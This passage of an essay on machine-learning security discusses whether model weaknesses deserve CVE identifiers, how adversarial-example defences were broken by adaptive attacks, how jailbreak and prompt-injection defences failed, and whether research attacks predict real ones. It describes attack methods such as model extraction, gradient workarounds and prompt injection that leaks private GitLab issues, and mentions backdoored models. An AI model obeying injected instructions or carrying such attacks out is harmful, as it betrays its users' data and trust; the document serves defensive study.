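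When Spring and colleagues applied the 2020 CVE rules to VU#425163, the rules seemed to require a single identifier for it. Several of the paper's authors and analysts at CERT/CC still thought it belonged in CWE. They pointed out that it had no owner, that some models hardly ever receive input from attackers, and that many organisations must promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier. The paper makes no final recommendation.

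### The current CVE rules

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Its only rule about AI is that organisations must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* lists this among the changes in version 4.0, from 2024.

Several general rules favour assigning an identifier to VU#425163. Organisations should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and also when they can't reach a clear decision. If a shared function can't be used securely, a single identifier must cover it. The rules cite the MD5 identifier as an example of a vulnerability that emerged as computers became faster.

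Other rules make it harder to count a weakness in a model as a vulnerability. Every record must name at least one affected product, and it is doubtful that gradient descent qualifies as one. The ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, which would probably exclude McAfee's evasion of its own malware detector. Physical attacks don't normally count either, unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against them. It is unclear whether the rule on physical attacks covers tape on a road sign, because the attacker never touches the car.

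By October 2025, an AI working group had drafted a playbook with more specific guidance on when flaws in AI systems should receive identifiers, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar view and defends it at length. Its argument has three steps:

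1. A CVE identifier marks a discrete weakness that somebody can fix.
2. Susceptibility to attack belongs to learned models as a class, so an identifier for one model tells its users nothing specific.
3. The fixable flaw is in the application that exposes the model or the framework that loads it, so the identifier should go there.

NVIDIA attributes several kinds of attack to flaws in the software around the model. If an attacker copies a model by querying it, the service allowed too many queries or returned too much detail. If a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it, the file format is unsafe, and converting the file to a safer format removes the risk. NVIDIA is clearly right about the second example, since the attack has nothing to do with the model's predictions. It treats adversarial examples the same way, saying that the application failed to detect or limit hostile inputs.

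The claim that identifiers are for fixable weaknesses conflicts with the current rules, which recommend assigning them even without a fix. NVIDIA still has a practical point, because an identifier that nobody can act on wastes time. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub alone had already published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026, and that developers were struggling with the volume of reports. But Keller, who works for a security vendor, argues in *No CVE, no problem?* that the lack of a common standard for AI vulnerabilities leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs. People can also act on a warning without a patch, for instance by not putting a particular model in a car.

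Learned models are generally susceptible to attack, but not equally so. Wang's team found attacks that hid a stop sign from one car but not from another, which a buyer might well want to know. A flaw that affects a whole class could also justify one shared identifier, as it did for MD5.

Blaming the application makes most sense when it could have checked the model's output, as Tesla's software could have checked the 85 mph reading. But a car can't restrict who shows it signs, and its software may be unable to recognise a hostile one. NVIDIA also argues that an attacked model is still performing inference "as designed", but a design can itself be vulnerable, as MD5's was.

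NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it has an interest in keeping identifiers off them. But it also makes software for running models, and under its argument, identifiers would go to that software.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model whose training data someone has poisoned to plant a backdoor. Such a model may deserve a CVE identifier because the harmful behaviour belongs to one particular set of weights, which users can identify and stop using. The current rules also allow identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious. This exception implies that a model can have a flaw of its own. An accidental flaw that is specific to one model and fixable by its maker should then qualify too, as the Face ID flaw apparently did.

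### A copied spam filter

CVE-2019-20634 is a good test of this argument because it concerns an attack on a commercial machine-learning model. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes how an attacker could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email filter left in message headers and use them to train a copy of its classifier, a technique called model extraction. By studying the copy, the attacker could then learn to write malicious emails that received better scores, which is called evasion.

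The usual categories for software flaws fit CVE-2019-20634 poorly. Its record gives the affected versions as those up to 8 September 2019, a date rather than a version number. NVD files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", and an older set of fields in the CVE Program's record lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a".

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7. The Croatian record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), uses an older version of the scale and shows a partial loss of confidentiality but none of integrity. That rating covers the leaked scores but not the malicious emails that might get through as a result.

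The case partly supports NVIDIA, because the identifier named an application, and the application could stop revealing its scores. But the scores helped an attacker only because well-chosen wording could fool the classifier. Hiding the scores would make the attack harder without removing that weakness, and an attacker could still learn something from which emails arrived.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that customers commonly use the MLX engine together with another scoring service. An attack that fools MLX therefore succeeds at the model level but would not always succeed at the system level by getting an email delivered.

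### Flaws in model-serving software

In a University of Maryland study, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the software around language models. They tested two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, which group requests from many users and store intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Their tool, GRIEF, is a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test inputs in search of failures. Each request is valid on its own, but GRIEF varies how several requests overlap in time.

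Brachfeld (2026) reports in a university article that the team had found 16 flaws by July 2026. Developers had confirmed 10, and four had CVE identifiers. The paper's May version reported 15 flaws and two identifiers. One flaw caused the server to reuse stored results from another request, so one user's answer contained a value from someone else's prompt. Another let a single type of request make unrelated users wait 1,361 times as long for the first piece of their answer, and then stall them completely.

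These are implementation flaws, because the server mishandled requests that the model would have processed correctly. A user who sees only a wrong answer can't easily tell, and Brachfeld notes that people often assume the model is hallucinating. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a way to separate the server's mistakes from the model's ordinary variation. They rerun the suspicious requests under controlled conditions with random choice switched off, and find the first position $p$ at which the new output differs from the old. They then calculate

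$$\Delta = L_p(y'_p) - L_p(y_p)$$

where $y_p$ is the original token (a word or part of one), $y'_p$ is the new token, and $L_p$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token in the rerun. If $\Delta$ is small and the original token is still among the likeliest, the two were nearly tied and the team dismisses the difference. If $\Delta$ is 4.6, the new token is about 100 times as probable as the original, which suggests that the server interfered the first time.

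The software flaw here depends on the timing of other people's requests, and it can be detected because the model behaves consistently enough in a controlled rerun. This complicates the idea that software flaws reproduce exactly and model errors do not.

The study supports NVIDIA's view that serious flaws exist outside the model and that CVE identifiers suit them well. It can't show that flaws are more common there than in models, because GRIEF didn't test models for weaknesses. The paper was also still under review in July.

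### Prompt injection and SQL injection

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A badly written website might paste a visitor's text straight into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The database works correctly, and the fault is in the website. Its developers can fix the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

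David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is misleading because current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside the prompt. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains that the remedies for SQL injection depend on separating data from instructions, which language models can't reliably tell apart.

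The NCSC advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies", assistants that an outsider can trick into misusing their authority.

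This undermines NVIDIA's analogy, because an application can't be faulted for lacking a complete remedy when none exists. Much of NVIDIA's practical advice still holds, since the application still controls what the model can access. An assistant without access to a user's emails can't forward them to a stranger, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

CVE records already include flaws that involve language models. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software developers. Like a record for ordinary software, it lists a product and exact ranges of affected versions, such as 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2. The general weakness has its own CWE entry. GitLab could close this route to its private issues without changing how language models read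 text, but the next developer who connects a model to private data will face the same weakness.

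## Repair: what can be done about a weakness once it is found

Whether GitLab's fix counts as a repair depends on what "repair" means, and so does the truth of McAfee's fourth premise, that the weaknesses researchers report get repaired. A developer may remove a weakness, so that no attack within a stated limit works any more. Failing that, the developer may make the weakness harder to exploit, so that an attacker needs a larger sticker or more computing time. The developer may also accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and design the product so that little harm follows.

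Fixing only the example a researcher reported, as may have happened with Mobileye's newer camera, is a weaker repair than any of these. To claim more than that, a developer needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

### Two lists, a month apart

In February 2020, McAfee listed protection methods that it described as commonly used, and said that each had pros and cons. They included feature squeezing, which simplifies an input before it reaches the model, and distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first. Others were adding noise, using several classifiers together, and combining such methods. The list also included "reject on negative impact", which removes training data that make a model worse, so it addresses poisoning rather than altered inputs.

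CERT/CC was much less hopeful a month later. It called adversarial training, which is not on McAfee's list, "the only well-tested defense", but said it makes attacks significantly harder without guaranteeing safety. It also said that preprocessing the data and obscuring the gradient do not work against an adversary who knows about them.

The two lists assume different attackers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes static attackers, who use existing attacks without knowing about the defence, from adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks around it. Several methods on McAfee's list did very well against static attackers. But security engineers normally assume that attackers will learn how a defence works, and by 2020 researchers had broken most of the methods on McAfee's list under that assumption.

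### How distillation hid the gradient

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* introduced defensive distillation in 2015. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation divides the scores by a constant $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer trains one network this way, records its probabilities for the training pictures, and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. The developer then removes the division and puts the second network into use.

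With $T = 20$, the second network has to learn scores about 20 times as large as usual to be equally confident. If there are two labels and the correct one leads by 100 once the division is removed, the wrong one has a probability of about $10^{-43}$, and the gradient of the loss shrinks in the same proportion. The computer is likely to round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. The 2015 paper reported gradients up to $10^{30}$ times smaller.

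The attacker can make the gradient usable by dividing the scores by a constant again, which doesn't change which label scores highest. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made this and two other minor changes to a standard attack. They got the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) noted that distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The paper's new attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, which showed that distillation had made the weakness harder to see but had not removed it. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradient.

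### Squeezing, noise and combined defences

Feature squeezing simplifies a picture in ways that are meant to remove an attacker's changes. One version rounds each pixel to one of a few possible values, which should remove tiny changes to many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which should remove large changes to a few pixels. A detector then compares the model's answers on the original and simplified pictures and flags the original if they differ too much.

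Xu, Evans and Qi did not present feature squeezing as a cure. In their conference talk, *Feature Squeezing* (2018), they described training a perfect vision model as "Infeasible yet" and the alternative, making adversarial examples harder to find, as an "Arms race!"

An early version of the detector was right 99.74% of the time on a mixture of ordinary pictures and static attacks. Warren He and colleagues then attacked it adaptively, searching for perturbations that still worked after squeezing. They restarted the search from different random points and kept the smallest perturbation that succeeded. They fooled the classifier on every picture they tried against each squeezing method in the table below, which gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations they needed.

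| Defence | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

Reducing the brightness levels therefore forced the attacker to make changes about three to four times as large, though He and colleagues still considered them small. Smoothing had no such effect. The combined detector was not much stronger than reducing the brightness levels alone.

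They also tested three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one. Combining defences works well when each catches what the others miss, but here the same adversarial examples often got past several detectors. This transfer helps an attacker against a group of defences for the same reason it helps against an unknown camera.

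Adding noise fails for a different reason. If a product randomly alters each picture before classifying it, the gradient changes from one attempt to the next, but an attacker can average it over many random draws. This technique, called expectation over transformation, is also how the 3D-printed turtle was made to be classified as a rifle from many angles.

### Thirteen more defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven shared a common fault. They relied on making the gradient useless, whether or not their designers had intended this. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

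One attack deals with any preprocessing step $g$ that leaves a picture nearly unchanged. Rounding, for instance, is a staircase function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole system $f(g(x))$ vanishes. The attacker runs the real system forwards but pretends that $g(x) = x$ when calculating the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step. Over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

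Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms developers can check for. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. If any of these does not hold, the attack is probably malfunctioning, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

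Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen recent defences it examined, reducing each model's accuracy under attack to well below the published figure. The team told the developers beforehand, and all of them acknowledged that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

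The developers had often tested their defences with an attack that broke somebody else's. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single method would have worked on all thirteen defences, although their own attacks were usually simpler than those the developers had tried. Developers have to rule out every attack, when a critic needs to find only one, and they have less reason to keep looking. The paper, which CERT/CC's note cites, appeared in the same month as McAfee's list.

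### Training on attacks

Adversarial training has survived this scrutiny better than anything else. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to every picture:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

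The training program alternates between the two problems. It holds the parameters fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find a harmful perturbation $\delta$ for each picture. Then it holds the perturbations fixed, adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly, and repeats both steps on the adjusted model.

The attacks used in adversarial training have to be new each time, because a model trained on a fixed collection can learn to handle that collection and little else. The attacks also have to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that some developers who combined adversarial training with their own defence ended up with less resistance than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack used in training often failed to find adversarial examples.

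This makes training expensive. If the program takes ten attack steps per picture, each update requires about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a faint texture identifies cats correctly 95% of the time and the shape of the ears 85% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the texture with an invisible change. Ordinary training leads the model to rely on the texture. Adversarial training makes it rely more on the ears, so it makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs. This would be expected if, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, many of the patterns that attackers exploit also help the model classify ordinary inputs.

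A third drawback is that a model trained against slight changes to every pixel gains only limited protection against other kinds of change. McAfee's black tape changed a few pixels drastically, so a buyer who knew that a car's model resisted slight changes would still know little about whether it resisted the tape.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how often a model is right when a standard set of attacks may alter each picture. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 photographs and lets every pixel value change by 8/255, about 3% of the full range. In April 2026, the leading models had these results:

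| Test and model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second place | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The attacks cut accuracy from 93.68% to 73.71%, turning about one in five correct answers into mistakes, on small pictures with only ten possible labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels.

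There has been real progress since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with practically the same limit on how much each pixel could change. But the current leader trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and is still slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary network in the 2018 study, which reached 95%. Progress may also have stalled. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, collected 98 models from this leaderboard, and the newest dated from 2024.

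As in the earlier failures, standard attacks overstated the second-place model's robustness. It scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowered the score to 73.10%. A CIFAR-100 model with the same component fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under an adapted attack. All these figures are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack may lower them further.

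### Proofs with random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof, so defenders don't have to guess what the next attacker will try. Examples include the networks with a limited rate of change, described earlier, and randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in a 2019 paper. Randomized smoothing uses random noise, as one of McAfee's methods did, but takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

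The program makes copies of a picture, adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If $p$ is more than one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations.

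The reason is that a perturbation of length $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even then the winning label keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma} \right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the safe distance is 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.2 could lower the winning share from 90% to 68%, but the label would stay the same.

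That distance is short. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it 1.74, more than five times as far. More noise increases the guaranteed distance but also obscures the picture, which lowers accuracy. The program can also only estimate $p$ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a safe distance of 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies the distance rises to 0.95, but a car could hardly classify every camera frame that many times.

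Certified networks of the other kind avoid the sampling, but they are less accurate. *LipShiFT* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 models that classified between 71.8% and 78.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, and tested them against perturbations with a length of only 0.14. Certified defences can also be attacked, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes a "Shadow Attack" against them. If the proof is sound, such an attack has to use changes that the proof doesn't cover, but those changes may still be hard for people to notice.

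*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and practical robustness for systems in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST gave similar warnings and told organisations they may have to choose between accuracy and robustness. For image classifiers, McAfee's fourth premise is therefore mostly false if "repaired" means that the weakness is gone, though it is true of adversarial training in the weaker sense that attacks of a particular kind become harder.

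### Language models

Besides prompt injection, developers of language models face jailbreaks, in which users themselves get the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection or both. Some added protective wording to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs with another model, and some relied on a test meant to stay hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against the most resistant filter.

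The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where the researchers directly compared the participants with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. A short program is usually better than a person at attacking image classifiers, so a developer can test a defence with little effort. But a language-model developer who runs only automated attacks may miss what people would find.

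Nasr and colleagues made their tests demanding by giving attackers plenty of computing power. In the tests of filters, the automated attacker also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which a criminal might not have. Attackers did not always need to know about the defence, though. Against one of the secret tests, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The researchers still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers. They think training on known attacks failed because it repeated image researchers' mistake of relying on fixed collections of attacks.

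The defences they broke are from 2025 or earlier, and today's may be better, but it is hard to tell. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image attack may change each pixel value only by a set amount, such as 8/255, and it succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no natural limit, because any text that produces the forbidden answer will do. Harmful answers also have no exact definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge them, and that model can be mistaken or fooled. Commercial developers update their models without notice, so an outsider whose attack stops working may not know whether the developer fixed the cause or blocked that wording.

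Some of this applies less to prompt injection, where Rando and colleagues acknowledge that goals are often clear. For example, testers can check whether an agent sent an email it should not have sent. The difficulty is in building realistic tests and searching the enormous range of possible texts.

They also discuss whether the field is advancing. They see barely any improvement against the best attacks, but accept that newer models may be harder than older ones to attack by typical methods. A company that receives thousands of clumsy attacks a day benefits from stopping most of them, but a bank can't rely on an assistant that one skilled attacker can redirect.

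### Checks outside the model

A different design could have prevented the car in McAfee's Tesla test from accelerating, even with the same weak camera. CERT/CC recommended this approach, known as defence in depth, alongside adversarial training.

A car could compare the sign with a map and obey the lower of the two limits. If the camera reads 85 and the map gives 35, the car stays at 35. If roadworks have lowered the limit to 25, the car obeys the sign. Under this rule, the car would drive too slowly wherever the limit had risen after the map was made, and an attacker could still slow it down with a false reading of 15.

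The camera misread the taped sign in 58% of McAfee's tries. If the map were dangerously wrong on 1% of roads, an attacker who chose a road at random would succeed about 0.6% of the time. But an attacker who knew where the map was wrong would choose one of those roads and succeed 58% of the time. The map also has to be independent of the camera. If a manufacturer builds its map from the signs its customers' cars read, a misreading shared by many cars could end up in the map.

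A second sensor helps under the same condition. The same sticker may also fool another camera with a different model, since attacks transfer between models. Radar can't read signs, so paint on a stop sign doesn't affect it, but it can detect a lorry crossing the road. Software around the model can also help against one attack and make another more effective, as the memory for detected signs did.

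Watching for attacks is hard. McAfee advised companies to monitor changes in a model's error rates and to keep people involved in its decisions. This advice suits a malware detector that examines millions of files, but a car may encounter an altered sign only once. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) identifies a more basic problem. Because a model does a statistical task, the defender may not know whether its odd behavior is due to an attack or just an unfamiliar input. The paper nevertheless reports that four established practices from systems security made machine-learning products safer.

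The most dependable way to protect an AI agent is to restrict what it can do. Withholding permission to send email, for example, gives a firmer guarantee than any of the twelve defences did, and the developer can do it without first solving prompt injection.

Repair is difficult because people want assistants that both read and act. A developer can require the user to approve every message to a new address, but a user who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Even a user who reads them may miss an attack, since many of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues collected did not look harmful. The developer could instead withdraw the assistant's access to private files once it has opened an outside page. The assistant then could not leak those files, but it also could not compare a supplier's website with last year's invoices.

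## Anticipation: whether early attacks by researchers predict real ones

A developer who can't fully remove a weakness needs time to design around it, so an early warning is valuable. McAfee's third premise is that researchers can give this warning by finding attacks before adversaries do.

### Three meanings of "before"

Researchers might find an attack before a company releases the product, before attackers have anything to gain from using it, or before society depends on the product. A manufacturer that learns of a weakness before release can still change the camera or leave out a feature. After release, the manufacturer may be unable to change the hardware, but if attackers have no use for the attack yet, it can improve the next generation. If society doesn't yet depend on the product, people can stop using it without much disruption.

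In its introductory post, McAfee wrote that the industry could address the threat "before it becomes of real value to the adversary". McAfee can't have meant before the technology was released, because Mobileye's camera system was already in more than 40 million vehicles. In its post on the traffic-sign work, McAfee called the research "highly academic at this time", and Fortune reported that the company did not see the issue as a serious risk to motorists.

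The claim that researchers' attacks predict real ones is hard to test. If nobody tampers with road signs for ten years, the researchers may have been early, or the attack may never be worth the effort. We can't tell which until somebody carries out a real attack, and even then the warning was only useful if that attack resembles the one researchers described.

### The case for starting early

McAfee argued that sophisticated hackers were surely reading the research, which it said had grown from fewer than 50 articles in 2014 to over 1,500 in 2020. The post is from February 2020, so the second figure can't cover the full year. McAfee also said this might be the first time in cybersecurity that researchers had developed the attacks, detection methods and protections before criminals needed the attacks.

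O'Reilly's *You Created a Machine Learning Application. Now Make Sure It's Secure* argues from the history of ordinary software, whose developers did not deal with security problems early, and "we're paying the price now". The Code Red worm of 2001, for example, exploited an error in a single line of Microsoft's web-server software, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, a Microsoft study by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020). In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix all its known security bugs.

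The argument is stronger for cars than for web servers because cars are slower to repair. Microsoft could send its customers a patch, but neither Tesla nor Mobileye had plans to fix the cameras already on the road. If manufacturers leave old cameras as they are, a warning mainly helps the people who design new ones, so researchers have to be years ahead of attackers for most drivers to benefit.

### Rules that attackers do not follow

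Early attacks are a useful warning only if they resemble what adversaries will do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defences assumed an implausible attacker. They found the same rules in more than fifty papers: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, usually on the grounds that people must not notice the change.

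Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to get past copyright detection |
| Any input that looks genuine to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and the guards |
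| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or working malware |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a border. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but will settle for an obvious one if it works.

Their best-known example is a stop sign. An attacker could compute stickers that hide the sign from a self-driving car, but this takes expertise, and the stickers may not work on the car's model. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them over.

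The same reasoning applies to McAfee's tape. Someone who wanted Teslas to speed up could have put up a fake 85 mph sign. The tape is less conspicuous, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily need that advantage.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the rules against the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which its developers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When the team changed only the background and left the digit readable, the model got every picture wrong. In another test, the team drew a straight line at a random angle across the picture, which required no knowledge of the model. Half the time, they found a line that caused an error within about six attempts.

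Attackers may not have to alter inputs, because they can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It takes an average of 20 attempts against a model that is 95% accurate, but about 16 against the adversarially trained model that led RobustBench in April 2026, which is 93.68% accurate. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore makes this attack easier.

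Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with its claim that a model should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger share of all possible inputs. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models, and that their share of all inputs usually doesn't matter. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces inputs that make up a vanishingly small share of the total, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

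Goodfellow also thought developers should consider how often attackers will appear. In one comparison of three models, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Even an artificial attack can tell us something about how models fail. In 2014, Goodfellow and his colleagues intended small perturbations as a toy problem, easy to measure, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 the solutions did not seem to have carried over. The attacks may still have revealed a real weakness, but the defences mostly addressed the toy version.

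### What attackers were doing instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports in its abstract "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics against systems with machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The title came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

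In the slides for their February 2023 conference talk, the researchers describe three case studies. The first used a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to examine by hand. Most of the pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers studied a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

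This sample could easily have missed the attacks the researchers were looking for. It contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, but a successful gradient attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. McAfee's altered malware received a score of 100% benign, and a phishing page with a score like that would never have reached the experts. The study is good evidence that many attackers use old tricks, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that none of them compute gradients.

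The second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also doesn't return a decision immediately, so a spammer gets little feedback. An attack on the model alone would poorly predict whether spam gets through.

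The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency in queries, but a criminal paying for people's time might well prefer the method that took 608.

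Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted the cost of human work. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than their title.

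An attacker may also get the same result without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever change helps most, and repeats. A gradient only makes this search more efficient by indicating which changes are worth trying. If such attackers exist, research on gradient-based attacks would have anticipated the weakness they exploit, but not their method.

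### When a defence pays for itself

Attackers' habits affect whether a defence is worth buying. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors at the same rate whether or not it is under attack. The two models then cost the same when

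$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; (1-A+z)\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to $z = Ap$. If a normal model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

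The conclusion depends heavily on a successful attack costing the same as an ordinary error. If it costs 100 times as much, the robust model in the same example breaks even at an accuracy of only about 47%. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. They also note that companies can often reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

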